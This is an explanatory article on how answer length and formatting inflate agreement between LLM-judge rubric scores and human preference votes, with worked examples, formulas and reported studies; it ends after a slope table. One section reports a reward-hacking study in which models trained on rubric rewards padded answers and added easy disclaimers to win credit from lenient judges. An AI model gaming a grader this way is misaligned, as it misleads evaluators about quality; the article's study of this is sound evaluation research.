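# Length, formatting and style as confounders when rubric scores are validated against human preference

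## What is compared when rubric scores are checked against human preference

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a grader marks an answer. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use rubrics where no program can check the result, as with medical advice or a legal memo, and they often have another model, called an LLM judge, do the grading. Before relying on the scores, developers test whether the rubric captures what makes an answer good, usually by comparing the scores with human preferences. Readers see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the developers count how often the chosen answer also has the higher rubric score. However, a long answer with headers and lists tends to satisfy more criteria, and readers also tend to prefer it, so the two measures can agree for a reason that has little to do with quality.

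Take an invented example. Someone asks a chatbot whether a sourdough starter with grey liquid on top is ruined. The short answer has 33 words and no formatting: "No. The liquid is alcohol and water, and it means the starter has run out of flour to feed on. Pour it off or stir it in, then feed the starter as usual." The long answer runs to about 300 words under four headers, with bulleted lists. It contains the same verdict, explanation and advice. It also has a warning that mould or pink streaks mean the starter has to go, and a bread recipe that the user did not ask for. A five-item rubric gives these points:

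| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict: the starter is fine | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Explanation: the liquid means the starter needs feeding | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Instruction to remove or stir in the liquid, then feed | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Warning signs of real spoilage | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Material the user did not ask for | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Total, out of 20 | | 16 | 17 |
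| Rubric score | | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A reader who has never seen the rubric then compares the two answers and votes for the long one, which also scored higher on the rubric. The reader doesn't give a reason for the vote. They may have valued the warning about mould, or they may have glanced at the headers and assumed the long answer was more careful.

### From criteria to a score

All five criteria above take a yes-or-no verdict. Other criteria use ordered levels, such as a scale from 1 to 5, or unordered categories. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric grading, supports all three types in a single rubric. How an answer satisfies a criterion matters more for length than the type of verdict. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as the mould warning, and an absence-based criterion by leaving something out, such as the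 recipe. Four of the five criteria in the sourdough rubric are presence-based.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, scores answers in the same way. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave every criterion a value between −10 and +10 points. The rubric score is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

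Here $w_j$ is the value of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the grader finds the described behaviour in the answer and 0 if not. Negative criteria lower the numerator but not the denominator, so an answer reaches 1 only by earning every positive point and triggering no penalty.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure. The rubric awards 10 points if the first one or two sentences say to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The graded answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not say to call for help, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −0.12. On the same four criteria, one sentence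 telling the clinician to call the rapid response team would have scored 10 out of 25, or 0.40. A rubric that gives many points for one short instruction can therefore score a very short answer above a long one.

The 10-point deduction also shows that not every negative criterion is absence-based, because an answer avoids this penalty by adding the required content. Counting negative criteria therefore overestimates how much a rubric restrains length.

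Published accounts of HealthBench scoring differ on how they treat negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues clip every answer's score to the range from 0 to 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which cites the official protocol, lets a single conversation score below zero and clips only the mean over all conversations. Clipping each answer affects comparisons with human votes because answers scoring −0.12 and −0.60 both become zero, so they tie on the rubric even though a human reader may have found it easy to choose between them. Neither version adjusts for length, but a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, adds a length penalty.

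A rubric with only penalties needs a different rule because it has no positive points to divide by. Rao and Callison-Burch start the score at 1 and reduce it in proportion to the penalties triggered. If all the penalties are for things an answer should leave out, an empty answer scores 1.

### From votes to a ranking

A human preference vote is one person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. The best-known large collection comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A user types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading rubric. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast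 while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking.

Analysts treat undecided votes differently. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) drops "both bad" votes and counts a tie as half a win for each side. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, drop both, leaving only the pairs on which a voter had a clear favourite. Agreement figures from the two treatments are not directly comparable.

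Expert comparisons cost more per judgment and are usually far fewer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts for a benchmark of scientific question answering. The experts ranked sets of three reports on the same question with gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. The lawyers applied a rubric on some tasks and made pairwise choices on others, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The median time was 4.7 minutes for a rubric score and 1.9 minutes for a pairwise choice.

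Single votes say little about a system, so analysts combine them, most often with the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives each system $i$ one number, its strength $\theta_i$, and sets the probability that it beats system $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

If two systems have equal strength, each has a one-half probability of winning a comparison, and a lead of 1.1 raises the stronger system's probability to about 75%. Only differences in strength affect these probabilities, so the analyst sets one system's strength to zero. Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This is a logistic regression whose inputs mark the two systems in each comparison. Sorting the systems by strength gives the ranking.

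Each system's strength $\theta$ reflects whatever influenced the votes. If voters prefer long answers and one system usually writes them, its $\theta$ rises even if the substance of its answers stays the same. Because the model is a regression, an analyst can add other inputs, such as the difference in length between the two answers. Arena does this and calls it style control. LMArena's open-source ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, contains both the plain model and an extension for these inputs.

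### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which people chose the answer with the higher rubric score. The sourdough pair counts as a success. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Ties also need a rule, and they are common with small rubrics. Five yes-or-no items of equal weight, for example, allow only six different scores. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,147 answer pairs with human-written rubrics, reports four to six items for most prompts. *GenRubric* (2026), which compares machine-written rubrics with expert ones, treats a tie as a separate outcome, so a pair counts as correct only if both rubrics order it the same way or both tie. Another option is to leave out pairs whose rubric scores are close, as *Rubricon* (2026) does when it reports selective accuracy. With a minimum gap of 0.10, the sourdough pair would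 be left out because its scores differ by only 0.05. Leaving out close pairs usually raises accuracy, but the answers in the remaining pairs may also differ more in length than in the full set.

The reverse happens when researchers deliberately collect hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs with complex prompts, faulty reasoning or misleading surface features, including some in which the rejected answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one. Standard LLM judges and reward models (models trained to predict preferences) scored roughly 40 to 50% on the set, which is about chance or worse.

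Human disagreement limits the accuracy a rubric can reach. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper bound and compares it with the 65.7% accuracy of its trained rubric generator. But if the label is a majority vote, a good rubric could match it more than 71.4% of the time, because a majority is more consistent than any one expert.

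Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$. The expected agreement $p_e$ follows from how often each side gives each verdict, assuming the verdicts are otherwise unrelated. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The correction for chance can be large. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of preferences and Gemini-2.5-Pro on 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

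Kappa does not normally correct for a shared preference for long answers. If the two answers appear in random order, the verdicts "first" and "second" each come up about half the time, so the expected chance agreement $p_e$ stays near 0.5 whatever the raters like. Agreement that comes from a shared preference for length then counts as agreement above chance.

Validation studies compare whole rankings using a rank correlation. Kendall's tau is the number of system pairs that both rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so tau is 0.89 if the rankings disagree on two pairs and 0.67 if they disagree on six. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation computed on the ranks. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

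### Answer level and system level

Accuracy and kappa usually measure agreement on individual answers, while rank correlation across systems measures agreement after averaging, and the two can differ widely. Han and Kim had five LLM judges, working without rubrics, re-judge 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine systems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached a kappa of only 0.30 with the human votes, but its ranking of the systems had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking. GPT-6 Luna scored low on both, with a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17. Hwang and colleagues, whose benchmark does include a rubric, found a tau-b of 0.25 for individual answers and 0.40 for systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) adds that the judges' relative performance changes between the two levels, so a judge picked for its accuracy on single answers may be the wrong one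 for building a leaderboard.

Validations often don't report agreement both across systems and across individual answers. Hwang and colleagues tabulate twelve benchmarks for research-style answers that check their scores against people. Eleven report an overall agreement figure and four report a correlation across systems, but only their own study reports a correlation across individual answers. The benchmarks that used pairwise preferences compared three to seven systems. Four systems form only six pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes Kendall's tau by a third.

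Averaging hundreds of votes also evens out one voter's lapse of attention, but not a system's tendency to write long answers, which is present in nearly every answer. If rubric scores and votes both rise with length, both rankings will partly sort the systems by how much they write, and the correlation between them may look excellent as a result.

### Confounder and mediator

A confounder is a variable that influences both the rubric score and the human preference, and so makes them agree even when they don't both measure quality. In the sourdough pair, length is a confounder if the long answer scored higher because 300 words cover more things than 33, and won the vote because headers and lists look thorough. A mediator is a variable through which quality affects the two measures. Length is a mediator if the warning about mould makes the answer both better and longer.

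Two edits to the answers would help to tell these apart. The first removes the warning from the long answer but keeps its headers and recipe. The long answer's score then falls to 13 out of 20, or 0.65, well below the short answer's 0.80, and a reader who still votes for it was probably not voting for the warning. The second edit instead adds the warning to the short answer as one plain sentence. This raises the short answer's score to 1.0, and a reader who cares about the content should switch to it.

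The two are rarely this easy to separate in real data. Yang and colleagues note that good legal work often shows in edge cases and attention to detail, which may require a longer text, but that human preferences are also known to have a length bias. Whether length deserves credit depends on the task and the reader. Yang and colleagues also caution that raters can agree closely because they all rely on surface cues only loosely related to quality.

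High agreement between rubric scores and human votes may not show that the rubric measures quality, because both can rise with length and formatting even when the extra text does not improve the answer. How much of the agreement comes from this depends on how strongly each rises with length, which the agreement figure alone does not show.

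## How much agreement length alone can produce

Take a set of answer pairs in which the two answers always differ in length and neither the votes nor the rubric scores tie. Let $h$ be the share of pairs in which readers vote for the longer answer, and $r$ the share in which the longer answer has the higher rubric score. Now suppose the two measures have nothing in common except length, so that once you know which answer is longer, the vote tells you nothing more about the rubric scores. Votes and scores then both favour the longer answer with probability $hr$, and both favour the shorter one with probability $(1-h)(1-r)$. The expected agreement is the sum:

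$$A_0 = hr + (1-h)(1-r)$$

With $h = 0.65$ and $r = 0.80$, the length-only baseline is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59, so a rubric that captures nothing readers care about except length would still match 59% of their votes.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied this formula earlier to people and image classifiers, to calculate how often two independent observers should both be right or both be wrong about the same picture. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that two such observers who are each 95% accurate will agree on 90.5% of pictures, because both are usually right. The length-only baseline uses the same formula, with the rate of choosing the longer response in place of accuracy.

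Rearranging the formula shows when length inflates agreement:

$$A_0 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(h-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(r-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If either measure is unrelated to length, the second term is zero and the baseline is 0.50. The baseline is higher if both measures tend to favor longer answers or both tend to favor shorter ones, and lower if they tend in opposite directions. A rubric with many penalties for padding might score the longer answer higher in only 30% of pairs, which gives a baseline of 0.44 with $h$ still at 0.65. Such a rubric could capture something readers value and still agree with their preferences in only 50% of pairs.

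If readers choose the longer answer 65% of the time, length alone can produce at most 65% agreement, and only if the longer answer always has the higher rubric score. The documentation of *AlpacaEval*, an automatic benchmark for chat models, includes an evaluator that always picks the longer answer. It matched the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as a single human annotator matched the majority of the others (65.7%).

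*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve LLM judges with human annotators in seven languages. On overall quality, the annotators favoured the longer answer 67.8% of the time and the judges 71.0%, which gives a baseline of about 0.57. Those judges compared whole answers without a checklist, so a rubric's $r$ could be quite different.

### An invented table of 1,000 pairs

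The following counts are invented. They use the same tendencies as the first example, $h = 0.65$ and $r = 0.80$.

| | Readers chose the longer answer | Readers chose the shorter answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer has the higher rubric score | 585 | 215 | 800 |
| Shorter answer has the higher rubric score | 65 | 135 | 200 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

Votes and rubric scores agree on 585 + 135 = 720 pairs, or 72%. If length were all they shared, we would expect them to agree on 590 pairs, with both favouring the longer answer in 520 and the shorter in 70. Guessing would produce 500 agreements. Length alone therefore accounts for 90 of the 220 agreements above guessing, leaving 130. The 72% is also above the 65% ceiling, so the rubric and the readers must share something besides a preference for length, possibly a preference for certain formatting.

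Cohen's kappa gives two different results for this table, depending on how the analyst labels the verdicts. If the analyst records which side of the screen won, and the answers appeared in random order, the expected chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.44$$

The analyst can instead record whether the longer or the shorter answer won. The same 720 pairs still agree, but $p_e$ is now 0.59 and kappa falls to

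$$\kappa = \frac{0.72-0.59}{1-0.59} \approx 0.32$$

The random order hides a preference for long answers when the labels are "left" and "right". When the labels are "longer" and "shorter", the preference appears as a 65–35 split in the votes and an 80–20 split in the rubric scores. The agreement that these two splits would produce by themselves is the length-only baseline, and kappa computed with these labels counts it as chance.

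The usual verbal scales for kappa, on which 0.32 looks poor, don't suit recoded kappa. Readers favoured the longer answer in 65% of pairs and the rubric did so in 80%, so the two can agree on at most 85% of pairs. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives this limit for observers with unequal accuracy, and the same algebra applies here. Since 59% agreement is expected by chance, the highest possible recoded kappa is (0.85 − 0.59) / 0.41, or 0.63, about twice the observed 0.32.

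The pairs in the table can also be split by which answer readers chose. When readers chose the longer answer, the rubric agreed in 585 of 650 pairs, or 90%. When they chose the shorter one, it agreed in 135 of 350, or 39%. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the difference between these two accuracies, which is 51 points here. If a preference for length were all that the rubric and readers shared, the two figures would be 80% and 20%. The 39% is therefore more encouraging for this rubric than the 90%, even though it is below one half, because it is about 19 points higher than length alone would produce, while the 90% is only 10 points higher.

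The split also shows that overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. If readers had chosen the shorter answer in half the pairs and the two accuracies had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have been 64%. The same paper reports a larger drop for models that judge answers about images, with informativeness in place of length. In the original data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. After the researchers balanced the data to raise that share to half, accuracy fell to just above chance.

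These calculations use only which answer is longer, whereas a regression on the same pairs can also use the word counts. Recoding also discounts every shared preference for longer answers, including a justified one. In the original legal comparisons that Yang and colleagues collected, the longer answer was the one designed to be better in 99.3% of pairs. Two perfect raters would have a length-only baseline of nearly 0.99 on that set, so discounting length there would also discount quality.

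### When the preference grows with the length gap

So far $h$ and $r$ have been the same for every pair, but in practice they may depend on the difference in length. A reader may not notice ten extra words but will notice 300, and the longer answer also has room to satisfy more criteria. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found both effects with LLM judges in medicine, where doubling an answer's length was associated with a better rank and a higher rubric score.

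Suppose half the pairs have a large gap, with $h = 0.80$ and $r = 0.95$, and half have a small gap, with $h = 0.50$ and $r = 0.65$. The averages are still 0.65 and 0.80, but the baseline is 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77 for the large gaps and 0.50 for the small ones, which averages to 0.635 instead of 0.59. The baseline rises because both preferences are stronger on the same pairs. In general, applying the formula to the averages underestimates the baseline by twice the covariance between $h$ and $r$ across the groups. If the 1,000 invented pairs were split this way, the chance-corrected agreement would drop again, from 0.32 to (0.72 − 0.635) / 0.365, or 0.23.

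The preference for longer answers doesn't always keep growing with the gap in length. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of ten Indian languages, human annotators and a GPT-4 judge both favoured the longer answer more as the gap widened, but the preference weakened once the gap passed 100 words. The researchers suspected that the longest answers contained gibberish, because the models were weak in these languages. An analyst can allow for a pattern like this by computing the baseline separately for several ranges of the gap and then averaging.

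Other groupings, such as language, can matter as much as the length gap. In the data of Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators rating overall quality favoured the longer answer in 86.7% of Hindi comparisons, and the judges did so in about 80%, which gives a baseline of 72% agreement. For Spanish, the figures are 58.4% and about 72%, and the baseline is 54%. Observed agreement of 72% would therefore be well above the baseline for Spanish but only equal to it for Hindi.

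The Hindi figures also show a weakness in the common check of whether a judge favours long answers more than people do. The judges would pass because they favoured long answers less than the Hindi annotators did, yet Hindi has the highest baseline of the seven languages. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about software repositories, similarly correlates answer length with the difference between LLM and human scores and finds a weak relationship (0.179). Subtracting one set of scores from the other cancels any length effect they share. The paper's second check is more useful here because it correlates the two sets of scores within ranges of answer length. The correlation is at least 0.92 in each range, although the top range has no upper limit, so answers in it may still differ a good deal in length.

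A dataset can also rule out the problem by design. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs labelled with the better answer. Among the pairs whose lengths clearly differ, the better answer is the longer one 49.9% of the time, and the split is close to even for both moderate and large gaps. A judge that always chose the longer answer, or always the shorter, would therefore be right about half the time, so length preference can't explain the accuracy of around 90% that each of the two judges tested achieved.

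### Correlations across systems

When a validation compares rankings of systems, there are no longer-or-shorter verdicts to recode, since each system enters with an average rubric score, a human rating and an average answer length. Analysts usually turn to the partial correlation. They fit a straight line that predicts the rubric scores from length and another that predicts the human ratings from length, and then correlate what the two lines fail to predict. Three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate the result:

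$$\rho_{RH\cdot L} = \frac{\rho_{RH}-\rho_{RL}\,\rho_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{RL}^2)(1-\rho_{HL}^2)}}$$

In an invented example, rubric scores and human ratings correlate at 0.70, which many validations would report as a success. Length correlates at 0.60 with the rubric scores and at 0.70 with the human ratings. If length were the only link between the two, they would correlate at 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, which is the system-level counterpart of the length-only baseline. Subtracting this from 0.70 leaves 0.28, and dividing by $\sqrt{(1 - 0.60^2)(1 - 0.70^2)} \approx 0.57$ to rescale to the variation that length leaves unexplained gives a partial correlation of 0.49.

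The hypothetical length correlations are fairly high but plausible. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human scores correlated with word count at 0.71 on one set of essays, though this was measured across individual essays rather than systems.

Controlling for length can also raise a correlation. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small LLM judges score 300 answers. Human scores rose slightly with length, as did LLaMA-3-8B's, and controlling for length lowered that judge's correlation with the human scores from 0.275 to 0.265. Qwen2.5-7B tended to give longer answers slightly lower scores, and controlling for length raised its correlation from 0.340 to 0.364. These changes are small, but half the answers had no more than 77 characters, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of length when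 one answer has 300 words and another has 30.

When whole systems are compared, the adjustment for length uses very few data points, because each system has its own typical length and enters the calculation only once, even though it may contribute thousands of answers. Five models wrote the answers in the English part of Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark. Four averaged between 200 and 246 words, and Llama 3 averaged 320. Any correlation with length across these five depends heavily on how well Llama 3 does.

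Nine systems are also too few for a reliable estimate. By the standard approximation, a partial correlation of 0.49 across nine systems has a 95% interval from about −0.33 to 0.89. The length correlations used in the formula are just as uncertain, and small changes in them can alter the result substantially. If both were 0.80, the same raw correlation of 0.70 would give a partial correlation of only 0.17. More votes per system would make each rating more precise but would not increase the number of systems. In an *AlpacaEval* comparison of nine models, the leaderboard produced by always choosing the longer answer had a Pearson correlation of 0.56 with the human leaderboard but a Spearman correlation of only 0.27. The documentation warns that nine models are too few for a reliable figure.

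A length effect measured on individual answers may not carry over to whole systems. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six LLM judges used a rubric to grade six sets of answers. Within a typical question, longer answers scored higher, with rank correlations from 0.60 to 0.74. But three sets from one model averaged about 230 characters per answer and three from another about 520, and the two groups had nearly identical mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868. The paper concludes that the judges rewarded the criteria an answer covered and not its length. That is plausible, but six sets with only two typical lengths are weak evidence for it, because a reward for length could have offset weaker content from the wordier model and produced the same group means.

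### What a partial correlation leaves in

A partial correlation removes only the linear part of the length effect. If ratings rise with length up to 400 words and then fall, as they might when readers lose patience, some of the effect remains in both measures and still makes them agree. Using the logarithm of length or adding a curved term can help, but nine systems provide little information, and each extra term uses up some of it.

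Formatting is harder to deal with because it is related to length but distinct from it. If rubric scores and human ratings each correlate at 0.70 with the number of lists in a system's answers and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.49. If list use correlates with length at 0.50, and length is otherwise unrelated to the scores and ratings, controlling for length lowers this spurious correlation only to 0.42. The analyst may mistake the small drop for proof that surface features don't matter.

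*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared models trained to score dialogue against two crude measures, the length of a reply and its perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to a language model). On one dataset, the two measures combined tracked human scores better than any of the trained models did, although neither measure alone beat them.

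Durmus and colleagues also tested how well automatic metrics rank 16 summarisation systems by faithfulness to the source article. One trained metric ordered about 80% of system pairs as people did, and so did a simple measure of how much text a summary copies from the article in long stretches. The researchers then kept only the systems that people rated as faithful and that copied little, so that copying could no longer distinguish them. The trained metric's accuracy fell to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

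## Testing whether a rubric rewards length and formatting

The length-only baseline depends on $r$, the share of pairs in which the longer answer has the higher rubric score. A high $r$ can come from the criteria, from the judge that applies them, or from good models that happen to write more. Counting pairs doesn't distinguish these causes, and anyone who wants to repair the rubric needs to know which one is responsible.

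### How extra text earns points

A longer answer has more chances to meet presence-based criteria. As a rough model, suppose that an answer makes $n$ separate points and that each has the same small probability $p$ of meeting a given criterion. The probability that at least one of them meets it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, an answer that makes 5 points meets the criterion 23% of the time, and one that makes 20 points meets it 64% of the time. Each additional point raises the probability by less than the one before. Competent writers put the most important points first, so the probability levels off sooner for their answers.

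A judge that gives credit for near misses effectively raises $p$. At $p = 0.08$, the short answer's figure rises to 34% and the long answer's to 81%, which widens the gap between them from about 42 points to 47. But leniency narrows the gap on easy criteria, because the long answer would have met them anyway.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied such near misses in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning, using one LLM judge's rubric score as the reward, and had three stronger judges check the grading. They found 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three stronger judges rejected. In 32.9% of these cases, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. In 21.1%, the answer was merely on the right topic, and in 17.9%, the training judge inferred a claim that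 was not in the answer.

The judges' errors are also more often lenient than strict. On science answers, GPT-4o-mini credited criteria that the panel's majority rejected in 19.8% of judgments and did the reverse in 4.4%. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%. A long answer that touches on many topics gives a lenient judge more chances to credit criteria wrongly, but only counting the errors by answer length would show how much they raise the answer's score.

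Most rubrics also deduct few points for excess content. The sourdough rubric deducted 3 points for the unrequested recipe, and without that deduction the long answer would have scored 1.0 against 0.80 for the short one. Mahmoud and colleagues had an LLM classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, and presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. The share is lower in HealthBench, at 76.1%.

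Some criteria explicitly reward formatting. One of the 29 general medical criteria that Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Health-SCORE* calls for sections, headers, bullet points and bold text. An answer can meet such a criterion without containing any more medical information.

### Correlating score with length within each prompt

The easiest test needs only existing scores. The analyst takes several answers to each prompt, subtracts the prompt's average length and average score from each answer's length and score, and correlates the two sets of differences.

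Each prompt's mean length and mean score need to be subtracted because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 0.80 and 0.90, while two answers to a hard prompt have 400 and 500 words and score 0.30 and 0.40. Across all four answers, length and score have a strong negative correlation, since the hard prompt has longer answers and lower scores. But within each prompt, the longer answer scores 0.10 more. After subtraction, both prompts give the same two data points, −50 words with −0.05 and +50 words with +0.05, and the correlation is 1.

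Mahmoud and colleagues ran this test on answers to 500 prompts from eight versions of a model, saved at different stages of its training. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and within prompts the rubric score correlated with length at 0.512. Differences in difficulty between prompts also distorted their pooled results. When they pooled all prompts, answers with higher rubric scores appeared to contain no more false claims than others, or even fewer, but within prompts the correlation between rubric score and false claims was positive, at 0.183.

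All eight versions behind the 0.512 figure come from one training run, so any two quantities that rose steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one caused the other. Subtracting each version's average as well would remove this shared trend. The remaining correlation would show whether scores rose unusually far on the prompts where answers grew unusually long.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* avoids this problem because its answers come from eight finished models. Each model answered 620 questions from practising clinicians, and the same eight models then judged the answers. The analysis compared answers to the same question under the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43) and a rubric score 0.59 higher (0.53 to 0.64).

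The table that reports the 0.59 does not give its scale. The judges rated five qualities from 0 to 5, and the paper uses both the mean of the five ratings and their sum. The 0.59 is probably on the scale of the mean, because the paper defines a rubric score that way when it compares judges. It would then be about 12% of the scale, compared with about 2% on the 25-point sum. The improvement in rank is easier to interpret, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same LLM judge gave the scores and the ranking in a single reply. The physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so neither figure shows that doctors would have ranked the longer answers higher.

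Adjusting for the model makes the result stronger evidence than a plain correlation, because it compares each answer with what the same model usually writes. This rules out the explanation that the best models are also the wordiest. But a model may write more than usual because the question calls for a longer answer. The five qualities were accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and an answer that supports its advice more fully could deserve a higher mark on most of them.

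A validation should also report a slope, meaning the points gained per hundred words or per doubling of length. A correlation of 0.512 implies that length accounts for about a quarter of the variation in score within prompts, but it doesn't show how many points an extra paragraph adds. The exam-grading study, which found no advantage for the wordier model, suggests that the correlation may not hold across whole systems.

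### Comparing presence-based with absence-based criteria

The analyst can split the rubric into criteria that reward including required content and criteria that penalize mistakes or irrelevant material, then compute the within-prompt correlation between length and score for each part. If longer answers score higher because they come from a better writer, they should generally do better on both parts. If the extra length merely gives more chances to earn points, they should do better only on the first.

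One way to sort the criteria is to ask whether a blank page would meet them. A blank page meets "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", which is therefore absence-based, but fails "lists at least three symptoms", which is presence-based. HealthBench's penalty for not mentioning emergency help is also presence-based, because a blank page would incur it.

Mahmoud and colleagues split their rubrics more finely and obtained these correlations with length:

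| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Within-prompt correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 0.374 |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 0.323 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 0.296 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 0.421 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 0.113 |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 0.525 |
| Contains no errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 0.068 |
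| Avoids specified content | 5.0% | −0.087 |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | −0.005 |

Longer answers met more presence-based criteria, but length had almost no correlation with scores on the absence-based ones. Longer answers broke slightly more of the rules about what to leave out but scored slightly higher on the criteria for correctness, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The penalty for breaking those rules was too small to discourage length. A rubric that penalized excess would show a clearly negative correlation between length and score in the absence-based group.

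Of all the criterion types, safety disclaimers are the most strongly linked with length. They are also easy points to earn, because a model can add advice to see a doctor to almost any answer, whereas it can state a specific fact only if it has learned it. Over training, the share of disclaimer criteria that the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while the share for specific facts rose from 21.1% to 33.7%.

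The same pattern appeared when the researchers scored the model on HealthBench, whose rubrics it had not seen in training. Answers grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444. The satisfaction rate on presence-based criteria rose from 0.406 to 0.493, while the rate on absence-based criteria stayed at 0.71. HealthBench scores stopped rising near the end, when answers were about 3,400 characters long, which fits the flattening curve described above.

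This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, absence-based criteria are few, so an answer's score on them is noisy, and the noise pulls the correlation with length towards zero. An analyst can check for this by drawing equally small random sets of presence-based criteria and seeing whether their scores still correlate with length. Second, a gain confined to presence-based criteria may still be real, like the gain from the mould warning in the sourdough answer. The comparison shows which part of the rubric links length to the score, but it doesn't show whether the added material deserved the points.

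### Asking one model for three lengths

The two preceding tests rely on natural variation in answer length. A stronger test controls the length by asking one model for a concise, a default and a detailed answer to every prompt. This keeps the model's knowledge and the difficulty of the prompts the same in all three conditions.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much detail the prompt requested from two models on 406 clinical cases in Chinese. There were 284 short cases with an explicit clinical question and 122 complete laboratory reports in which the model had to find the problem itself. The three prompts asked the model to interpret the report "concisely but completely", simply to interpret it, or to interpret it in detail. The median length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers grew from 505.5 characters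 with the concise prompt to 1,904.5 with the detailed one, and that of Qwen3.8-Max's answers grew from 823.5 to 2,518.5.

The researchers gave no points for a case in which the answer made any safety-critical error. For each model and type of case, the researchers fitted a line through the three average scores and average lengths. The slopes, in rubric score per 1,000 characters, were:

| | Short cases (95% interval) | Laboratory reports (95% interval) |
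|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 (0.056 to 0.104) | 0.052 (0.033 to 0.071) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 (0.024 to 0.060) | 0.057 (0.033 to 0.083) |

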